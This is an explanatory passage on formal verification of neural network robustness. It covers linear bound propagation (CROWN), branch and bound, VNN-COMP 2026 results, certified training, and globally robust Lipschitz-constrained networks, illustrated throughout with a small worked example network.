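Linear bound propagation bounds each unit with two linear functions instead of two numbers, which keeps some of the information about how the unit depends on the input. CROWN is a widely used algorithm of this type.

The algorithm needs to know the range of each unit's input, from l to u. If l is at least 0 the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0 it is always off, so in both cases the unit is already linear. Otherwise the unit is called unstable, and CROWN encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines:

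α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for z between l and u.

The upper line connects the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unstable unit with its lower line if the unit raises the margin and with its upper line if the unit reduces it. After doing this for every layer, it has a linear function of the original input that never exceeds the margin. If this function has coefficients Aᵢ and constant c, its minimum over a box with centre x̂ and radius ε is Σ Aᵢx̂ᵢ − ε Σ |Aᵢ| + c. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for each unit's bounds.

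In the small network, the input of b ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so its upper line is 0.75(x + 0.5) + 0.375, or 0.75x + 0.75. Unit a raises the margin, so its lower line αx takes its place. This gives

margin ≥ 1 + αx − (0.75x + 0.75) = 0.25 + (α − 0.75)x.

The minimum of the right-hand side over all x between −1 and 1 is 0.25 − |α − 0.75|. A slope of 0 gives −0.5, no better than intervals, and a slope of 1 gives 0, which is still inconclusive. A slope of 0.75 removes x from the expression and gives 0.25. This proves the network is robust, although the true minimum is 0.5.

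A real network may have thousands of unstable units, each with its own slope. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, in small steps that increase the lower bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time and the result will still be sound.

Finding l and u for a unit in a deep layer requires the same backward calculation, starting from that unit. Hidden units usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so these intermediate bounds account for much of the computation. If they are loose, the lines for later layers will be loose too. The method is sound but not complete, and it tends to fail when a large radius leaves many units unstable over wide ranges.

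### The convex relaxation barrier

A bound may be too low to prove robustness because of the algorithm or because of the approximation it uses. For an unstable ReLU unit, the best approximation that considers only the unit's own input and output is a triangle, bounded below by the lines y = 0 and y = z and above by the line joining the endpoints of the graph. CROWN uses only one lower line at a time, so a linear program that uses the whole triangle for every unit might give a higher bound.

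Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They put the existing verifiers that they knew of based on linear-programming relaxations into one framework and computed the best result it allows for ReLU networks. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years and covered ordinary and robustly trained networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Solving the relaxation exactly did not significantly narrow the gap between what the faster verifiers could prove and what projected gradient descent could refute. Salman and colleagues concluded that this whole class of methods faces an inherent barrier.

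The small network has a barrier too. Even with the full triangle for both units, the smallest margin the approximation allows is 0.25, at x = 0, where it permits a = 0 and b = 0.75 although b is really 0.5. Optimising the slope had therefore already given the best bound that triangles allow. That bound proved robustness only because the true margin was large enough. If the margin were 0.7 + a − b, its true minimum would be 0.2, so the network would still be robust, but the best bound from triangles would be −0.05, and no choice of slopes could prove it.

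One way past the barrier is to describe each unit more precisely. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one unit at a time, but uses the range of each of the unit's inputs, not just the range of their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible algorithm restricted to triangles. The method cannot help in the small network, because each hidden unit there has only one input.

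Cutting planes can help there. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that is true of the network but does not follow from the approximation. In the small network, b never exceeds a by more than 0.5, so the verifier can add b ≤ a + 0.5. The margin 1 + a − b is then at least 0.5, which is its true minimum. The inequality works because it connects two units that the triangles treat separately. In a large network, it is hard to find useful inequalities among the immense number of candidates.

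GCP-CROWN and BICCOS extend CROWN by adding cutting planes to a search that splits the problem into cases. Zhou and colleagues compared them with β-CROWN, which splits without cutting planes. On a digit-recognition network with a radius of 0.3, BICCOS raised certified accuracy from β-CROWN's 71 percent to 76 percent, close to the upper limit of 76.5 percent. On a network for small colour photographs with a radius of 2/255, it raised certified accuracy from 47 to 51 percent, which left most of the gap to the upper limit of 65 percent.

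### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines lower bounds that are quick to compute with an exhaustive search. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards every part with a positive bound and keeps splitting the rest until no parts remain or it finds a counterexample.

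Splitting the small network's input range at x = 0 is enough to prove it robust. For x between 0 and 1, both units are on and the margin is exactly 0.5. For x between −1 and 0, a is off and the input of b ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5. The upper line for b becomes 0.5x + 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.5x, and so never below 0.5. The bound now equals the true minimum, and the same split would also prove the version with 0.7 in place of 1 robust. Splitting overcomes the barrier because a unit that is definitely on or off needs no triangle.

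A verifier with tighter bounds needs fewer splits. With intervals in place of linear bounds, the half from −1 to 0 still gives 0.5, but the half from 0 to 1 gives −0.5, the same as before any split. Dividing that half into two pieces gives 0 for each, which is not enough, but dividing it into four gives 0.25 for each and completes the proof. The proof therefore takes five pieces with intervals and at most two with linear bounds.

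A verifier can split either the input region or the units into cases. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, but halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually choose an unstable unit and consider separately the cases where it is on and off. Unit splitting is complete for ReLU networks if the verifier solves the final cases exactly, because the number of on/off patterns is finite. Input splitting may go on forever if the smallest margin is exactly zero. Both methods are sound as long as the bounds are sound. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially, and many searches reach a time limit and return "unknown".

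Splitting on a hidden unit adds an assumption about a value inside the network, such as "this unit is off". The verifier minimises linear bounds over a box of inputs, so the minimum can fall at an input that the assumption rules out. β-CROWN solves this by adding the assumption to the bound with a non-negative multiplier β. In the small network, suppose that a is off but the verifier keeps the original upper line for b. The bound is 0.25 − 0.75x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1, even though x cannot be positive when a is off. Since βx is never positive in this case, adding it keeps the bound valid. With β = 0.75, the bound becomes 0.25 for every x.

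This is better than −0.5 but worse than the 0.5 obtained by recalculating the line for b. For the version with 0.7, it would again give −0.05, so the verifier would have to split on b as well. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations keep the intermediate bounds from the start of the search anyway, because recalculating them for every case takes too much computation.

### Clipping and learning from conflicts

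Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, makes some of that recalculation fast enough to be practical. It uses linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed to remove parts of the input box that need no further checking. In the small network, a slope of 0 gave the bound 0.25 − 0.75x. Its minimum of −0.5 was inconclusive, but the bound is positive wherever x is less than 1/3, so only the inputs from 1/3 to 1 remain to be checked. Both units are on for all of these inputs, so the margin is exactly 0.5 and the proof needs no splits.

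With more than one input, the remaining region is usually not a box. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1, and only points with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 remain. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains these points, in which both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. This takes very little computation, but x₁ + x₂ can be as low as 1 in that box. "Complete clipping" uses the inequality itself when it bounds each unit, and obtains the correct minimum of 1.5. With one inequality, it finds the single multiplier it needs exactly, by sorting a list of candidate values. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi at similar accuracy.

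The number of subproblems is a poor measure of a verifier's speed. On a set of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds. On a set of networks for computer systems, it halved the number of subproblems but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because each subproblem required more work. Relaxed clipping took about 1,200 seconds on the same set.

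Clip-and-Verify is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines most of the methods described so far and won the 2026 neural network verification competition. According to its developers' description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN includes optimised linear bounds, branch and bound, and cutting planes. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming, with α-CROWN supplying tight limits for the units.

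Another weakness of plain branch and bound is that it does not record why a closed case was impossible. Reluplex already made some use of such reasons. If it finds a contradiction after eight nested splits but the fifth caused it, Reluplex can undo splits eight, seven and six at once. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) goes further with NeuralSAT, which adapts the conflict-driven search of modern SMT solvers.

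*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes how NeuralSAT works. The program assumes that a unit is on or off and derives any other unit states that follow logically. It then uses linear programming and approximate bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If one is, it makes another assumption; otherwise, it identifies which assumptions caused the conflict, stores a rule against that combination, and backtracks. The search ends when the rules exclude every pattern of on/off states, which proves the property, or when a complete pattern yields a counterexample. NeuralSAT can also restart the search and keep the stored rules.

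In the small network, "a on, b off" is impossible, so NeuralSAT could learn that b must be on whenever a is. Such rules help more in a large network. Suppose the program reaches a conflict after making 40 assumptions, only three of which caused it. A rule against that combination of three excludes one eighth of all on/off patterns, including patterns in parts of the search the program has not reached. If all 40 assumptions were needed to cause the conflict, the rule excludes only the case the program has just closed, and learning it gains nothing over ordinary branch and bound.

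## Which networks and perturbations can be verified today

The broadest comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. The 2026 edition tested thirteen verifiers on aircraft controllers, malware detectors, image classifiers and other networks.

### The 2026 competition

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 200 pictures. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. For photographs, the limit was often 100 seconds per picture. The organisers ran every verifier on rented servers of equal cost, and ten of the thirteen teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

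According to Ladner and colleagues, a verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and received nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". Speed within the time limit did not affect the score. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark received 100, which gave a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

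α,β-CROWN won with 2,344. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

A program called vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and 3,108 settled instances, ahead of verifiers that research groups had been developing for years. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Most of its methods, such as bound propagation and mixed-integer programming, were already well known. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

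### What the 94 percent depends on

The winner's 94 percent comes from benchmarks whose proposers chose the networks, the radii and the time limits, so it is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a user's own network. The participating teams voted on which benchmarks to include in the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24.

Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers, which have only 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these instances and 91 percent of the rest.

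The proposers made some benchmarks harder. For the vision transformers and for two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they removed pictures that a basic version of CROWN could already prove robust. A verifier's success rate on these benchmarks is therefore lower than it would be on a random sample. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
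|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly 1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

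Verifiers have become much faster at checking the ACAS Xu properties. When researchers first checked them, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

The traffic-sign networks show that accuracy is a poor predictor of provable robustness. The most accurate of the three recognises 96 percent of German signs correctly, but no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

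One entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops there even if the instance is still unsettled. It settled 1,551 instances, or 46 percent. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. Simple methods therefore find most of the counterexamples found in the competition, but most of the proofs need a search through cases or tighter bounds.

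### Size and difficulty

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as either of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The perturbations range from a single pixel to the whole image of 150,528 numbers. Fifteen of the proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. Ladner and colleagues do not give the radii, so the result does not show that VGG16 withstands changes as large as those in other benchmarks.

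The number of parameters mainly affects how long it takes to compute one set of bounds. The number of cases the verifier must then examine depends on how many units are unstable and how loose the bounds are. A small change to one pixel affects few units in the first layer of VGG16, because each unit there receives only a small patch of the image. Most of the network's units may then be either always on or always off across the perturbation set.

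The ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable units. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit always lies between 1 and 3, so that the unit is always on and outputs z. The expression ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 also equals z, but it contains two units that can each be on or off. The rewritten network is exactly as robust as the original, but the verifier has more cases to consider. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 instances in this benchmark, while SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 that were true.

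Memory directly limits the size of the networks that can be verified. To trace bounds from 100,000 units in one layer back to 100,000 units in another, a verifier may need a coefficient for every pair. At four bytes each, these 10 billion coefficients take up 40 gigabytes, more than the competition's graphics cards can hold. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies this memory as the practical limit, because standard programs keep all the weights and coefficients on one card. The paper adapts two techniques from the training of large models to divide the work among several cards. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, such as LipNeXt, avoid the problem because their certificates follow directly from the margin.

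### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the competition are small even by research standards. They have two or three layers and classify 59.8 and 62.2 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. The radius is 1/255, so each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most one step. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 instances undecided after 100 seconds each.

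Attention makes transformers hard to verify. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as square patches of an image or fragments of words, and represents each piece by a list of numbers. An attention layer replaces each list with a weighted average of lists computed from all the pieces. The weights come from multiplying two lists entry by entry, adding the products and applying softmax. Both lists depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers.

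If u and v each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 when both are 0, although the product there is 0. For a ReLU unit whose input lies in the same range, the bounds at 0 are 0 and 0.5. Splitting the range also helps less with products. A split at 0 makes a ReLU unit exactly linear on each side, while halving the range of u only halves the gap between the bounds on uv. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two kinds of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for the products in attention, to make verification more precise.

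The vision-transformer benchmark also uses simplified networks. They use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training, instead of layer normalisation, which rescales numbers by an amount that depends on the input.

α,β-CROWN officially lost this benchmark to a verifier called ACT, which the organisers credited with proving all 200 instances, most in little more than a second. But the benchmark's proposers had removed most pictures for which an attack succeeded, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are a safer measure of what verifiers can do.

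Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to language models. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) both use zonotopes, which describe each number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If two units have the values 1 + β and 2 + β, where β is one of these unknowns, the second is always exactly 1 more than the first. If the verifier kept only a separate interval for each unit, this difference could be anything from −1 to 3. When a layer is not linear, the verifier replaces it with a linear approximation and adds an interval that covers the error. In 2026 the developers of NeuralSAT proposed ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of values, intended for large GPT models.

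*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 12 transformer blocks and 124 million parameters. The method tries to prove that the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

These certificates are weaker than the proofs in the competition because their soundness appears to rest on experiments, which can miss rare failures. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54 percent, but some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, random sampling and attacks exposed no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny compared with the language models in wide use in 2026. Also, a small change to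 the numbers that represent a word usually does not correspond to any other word.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can make verification much easier by preparing for it during training. Training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the correct class has a large margin. For robustness, the developer would like to minimise the average, over the training examples, of the worst-case loss

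max L(f_θ(x′), y), over all x′ in the perturbation set of x.

Finding this maximum loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead runs an attack and uses the highest loss it finds, which may be below the maximum. Certified training uses a verifier's upper bound, which may overestimate the loss.

The most common form of certified training uses interval propagation. At each step, the program computes intervals for the network's margins and calculates the loss from their lower limits, so the loss can fall only if those limits rise. In a weighted sum, the width of the output interval is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Training therefore favours smaller weights and units that stay off throughout the perturbation set, which keeps the intervals narrow enough to prove robustness for some inputs.

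Training with interval bounds currently gives the best results, even though these bounds are looser than CROWN's, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The simplest version of interval training starts with the ordinary loss and gradually increases both the radius and the weight of the interval loss, because training with the full radius from the start is unstable.

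Newer methods combine the interval bound with an attack. MTL-IBP uses the loss

w · L_interval + (1 − w) · L_attack,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. For the one-input network in the previous section, the true smallest margin was 0.5 and the interval bound was −0.5. With two classes, the usual loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This gives 0.47 for the attack, which here finds the true worst case, and 0.97 for the interval bound. With w = 0.1 the combined loss is 0.52, close to the true value. Raising w puts more pressure on the network to become provable, usually at the expense of accuracy.

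Another method, SABR, computes intervals for a smaller box inside the perturbation set, centred on a point chosen by an attack. The smaller box gives narrower intervals but does not cover every permitted alteration, so SABR's loss, like MTL-IBP's, is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

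### Certified accuracy in 2026

For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. All six are convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The figures are percentages of the test images.

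| Pictures and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

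At 8/255, CNN-7's low certified accuracy reflects the network's weakness, and better verifiers would hardly raise it. Even if every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, certified accuracy would rise only from 35.49 to 36.83 percent. For about 20 percent of the images, the network gives the right answer but the verifier found a perturbation that changes it.

At 2/255 the limits of the verifier matter more. CNN-7 classifies between 66.04 and 72.62 percent of pictures correctly and robustly, and the wide network between 60.28 and 74.61 percent. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy.

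Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these ran for 832 hours, or almost 35 days on one machine, without producing an answer. The competition benchmark contains 60 of the tasks, chosen to include both quick ones and ones that had timed out, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

Kaulen and colleagues question whether such long time limits are worthwhile. When they compared many MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours and the same networks ranked best. They recommend that developers aim for networks that are quick to verify. This makes sense for anyone who must repeat verification after every update, but a long search may still be justified if a particular input matters enough.

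### Why accuracy falls

Ordinary training easily gives more than 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, over 30 percentage points more than certified training at 8/255. Part of this gap may be inherent in robustness. Suppose a faint tint of 0.01 identifies the right class in 95 percent of pictures, while the object's shape does so in only 80 percent. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will use the tint. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.02 can reverse the tint in any picture, so a robust classifier has to rely on shape, and its accuracy falls to 80 percent.

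Interval training penalises a network whenever the bound is loose, even if the network is already robust. In the one-input network, for example, training would still change the weights because the interval loss is 0.97. This rules out functions that are accurate and robust but that intervals cannot prove robust.

Kaulen and colleagues provide evidence that published methods had not reached a fundamental limit, at least for small radii. They searched automatically for good training settings and recorded the best combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, better settings alone recovered some of the lost accuracy. CROWN-IBP, an older method, gained almost 6 percentage points in ordinary accuracy over the best earlier results, and SABR improved by more than one point on both measures.

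At 8/255, old and new methods reach about the same certified accuracy, and plain interval training from 2018 is still among the best choices when ordinary accuracy matters most. The problem itself may allow little more, but the limit could equally come from the methods, which all rely on intervals, or from the network design, which was the same throughout Kaulen and colleagues' main comparisons.

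People can usually still recognise a picture after every colour value has changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. This suggests that a function that is both accurate and robust at this radius exists for most pictures, and that the large loss of accuracy is not inherent in the task. However, it may not be possible to find such a function from 50,000 training pictures, and a verifier may not be able to prove its robustness.

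Even the present figures may be somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate CIFAR-10 images, the trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy was worse for every method.

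## Robustness over all possible inputs

A certified accuracy of 66 percent is measured on a fixed set of test pictures. It does not guarantee that the classifier is robust at the next picture a user submits, because local robustness at one input implies nothing about inputs outside its perturbation set. A verifier can check the new picture when it arrives, but the check may take minutes and end in a timeout. Global robustness is a condition on every possible input, so developers can establish it once, before they release the classifier.

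### Why the plain definition fails

The obvious global definition requires any two nearby inputs to receive the same class:

for all x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′).

Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy this definition. Suppose a classifier labels one picture "cat" and another "dog". The first can be faded into the second in steps that each change no pixel by more than ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1 in L∞, ten steps are enough, and a smaller ε only requires more steps. If the definition held, no step would change the label, so the two pictures would have the same label.

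The label therefore changes somewhere along the fade. If the scores are continuous, the two highest scores are equal at that point, which lies on the decision boundary. Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together and still get different labels.

The argument relies on every intermediate picture being a possible input, including a blend of half a cat and half a dog. If the permitted inputs formed separate clusters more than ε apart, a classifier could use several classes and still satisfy the definition. Natural photographs may form such clusters, but a proof would need a formal description of them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, note that such a description generally does not exist, so they consider all inputs, including meaningless noise.

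The one-input network used earlier, with margin = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), does satisfy the plain definition at every radius. Its margin never falls below 0.5, so it never returns the other class. Lowering the constant from 1 to 0.25 gives a classifier that uses both classes:

margin = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5).

This margin is 0.25 up to x = −0.5, falls steadily to −0.25 at x = 0 and stays there. The decision boundary is at x = −0.25, so the inputs −0.26 and −0.24 get different labels.

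### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, repair the definition by giving the classifier an extra answer, ⊥, which means that it declines to choose a class. Writing F(x) for the answer, they require for all x and x′ that

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥, or F(x) = F(x′).

The classifier must now abstain in a strip at least ε wide between any two classes. With ε = 0.1, the two-class network could abstain between −0.30 and −0.20.

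Suppose a local verifier is attached to any classifier, and the classifier returns an answer only if the verifier proves local robustness at radius ε/2. Then any two inputs that are at most ε apart and both receive an answer must have the same class. Half the radius is enough because the point halfway between the two inputs is within ε/2 of each, so its class must match both of theirs.

A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition trivially. A classifier that abstains on every real photograph and answers only for noise also satisfies it, because the definition does not restrict where the strips lie. Leino and colleagues want a classifier that abstains only on inputs unlike the data. The definition does not require this, so they also measure how many test inputs receive a correct, certified answer.

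### Exempting uncertain answers

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the original set of answers and limit the guarantee to inputs with a large enough margin. For a class c and a threshold δ > 0, they require for every x and every x′ in its perturbation set that

if margin(x) ≥ δ, then class(x′) = class(x) = c,

where the margin is calculated with c as the intended class. They then look for the smallest δ for which this is true. In the two-class network with ε = 0.1, an input with a margin above 0.1 lies to the left of −0.35 and cannot reach the boundary at −0.25. Any threshold above 0.1 therefore works, and no lower threshold does.

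With ε = 0.3, the input −0.5 can cross the boundary by moving to −0.2, even though its margin of 0.25 is the highest the network ever produces. The condition therefore holds only for thresholds above 0.25, which no input reaches, so it guarantees nothing about any input. A threshold is informative only together with the margins the classifier gives to real data.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence by softmax probability instead and compares two conditions. The older one, published by Athavale and other colleagues in 2024, is asymmetric. If the confidence at x exceeds τ, every x′ within ε must have the same class, whatever the confidence at x′. The new condition is symmetric and requires the classes to agree only if the confidence exceeds τ at both inputs.

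If τ is 80 percent, a change from "dog" with 95 percent confidence to "cat" with 60 percent violates only the asymmetric condition. The weaker, symmetric condition is reasonable for a system that passes every answer with a confidence of at most 80 percent to a person. It is then the same as the definition with ⊥, where the system abstains on those answers. A system that acts on every answer needs the asymmetric condition.

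The midpoint argument also shows that a classifier satisfying the asymmetric condition at radius ε satisfies the symmetric one at 2ε, provided that every point between two inputs is itself an input. Athavale and colleagues give the example of a classifier with one input x and the scores x and 0. Its confidence is at least 75 percent when x is at least about 1.1 away from zero. With τ = 75 percent, the asymmetric condition therefore holds up to a radius of about 1.1 and the symmetric one up to about 2.2.

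### A safe radius from the steepest slope

Proving any of these conditions requires some control over how the network behaves everywhere. The simplest is a Lipschitz bound on the margin. If the margin m changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − K · ‖x′ − x‖,

which is positive as long as x′ is closer to x than m(x)/K. Once K is known for the whole network, a single run on any input, including one that nobody has seen before, gives the margin and with it a safe radius. If the bound L applies to the list of scores rather than the margin, and L2 measures both inputs and scores, then K = √2 · L, as Brau and colleagues explain. The factor is √2 because the difference between two scores changes most when one rises and the other falls by the same amount.

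The original network has margin 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), which equals 0.5 at x = 0. The margin's slope is −1 between −0.5 and 0 and zero elsewhere, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1 and the certified radius at x = 0 is 0.5.

The slope of a large network can't be read from a formula, and *LiST* notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. In the example network, the first layer maps x to (x, x + 0.5), so moving x by t moves this pair by √2 · t in L2. The ReLU units never increase a distance. The last layer computes a − b, which can change by up to √2 times the distance (a, b) moves. The product is √2 × √2 = 2, so the certified radius shrinks to 0.25.

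The decision never changes, however far x moves. The product is too high because a − b changes by the full factor of √2 only if a and b move in opposite directions, and here both rise with x. Even the exact constant understates how far x can move without changing the decision, because using it means allowing for the margin to fall at the steepest slope in any direction. From x = 0, the margin rises to the left and is flat to the right.

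In a deep network these overestimates multiply. If each of ten layers doubled the estimate unnecessarily, the bound would be 1,024 times too high.

A loose bound makes an abstaining classifier abstain more often. The two-class network can abstain whenever the size of its margin is at most Kε/2. With ε = 0.3 and the true K of 1, it abstains on inputs between −0.4 and −0.1 and answers everywhere else. With a poor estimate of K = 2, it abstains whenever the margin is between −0.3 and 0.3. Its margin is always in that range, so it is trivially robust because it never answers.

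Leino and colleagues build the rule into the network by adding an output for ⊥. Its score is the second-highest class score plus the most that an alteration within the radius could narrow the gap between that class and the top one. The network abstains if ⊥ has the highest score. Training uses an ordinary loss in which ⊥ is never the right answer, so increasing the network's margins or lowering its Lipschitz bound can reduce the loss.

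A global constant has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere, even if the network is nearly flat around the inputs that matter. A local constant would be smaller there, but a program would have to compute it afresh for each input. Leino and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of points that can be certified with local constants, some other function classifies them in the same way and certifies all of them with a single global constant. Two certified points with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so the function can place its boundary halfway between differently labelled neighbours and make the score grow with the distance from it. Training may not find such a function.

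### Networks with a built-in constant

Networks built from layers that cannot increase distances have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so there is no need to estimate it afterwards. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary ResNet-56 on the same CIFAR-10 picture. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but this falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

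Designers usually start from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Layers that shrink distances would also satisfy a bound of 1, but repeated shrinking leaves the network with tiny margins. Orthogonal layers preserve the size of every change, so the bound is valid and close to the true value.

An ordinary training step adds small corrections to a matrix, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. One remedy is to penalize the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. But a penalty only brings W close to orthogonal, and a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1.01 in each of 50 layers could have an overall constant of 1.64. Another approach trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal, as the layer's weights. For a two-by-two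 matrix, this exponential is a rotation, and training chooses the angle. However, the program has to recompute the exponential throughout training.

*LipNeXt* instead multiplies the current weights by a small rotation at each training step. Because the rotation is small, the first few terms of the matrix exponential's series approximate it accurately enough. After every pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. Its developers also prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The network therefore replaces convolutions with plain shifts combined with orthogonal matrices.

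A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough for useful certificates, because the margins may be close to zero. Training must also push each margin above √2 · ε. The table gives *LipNeXt*'s results as percentages of test images, with distance measured in L2.

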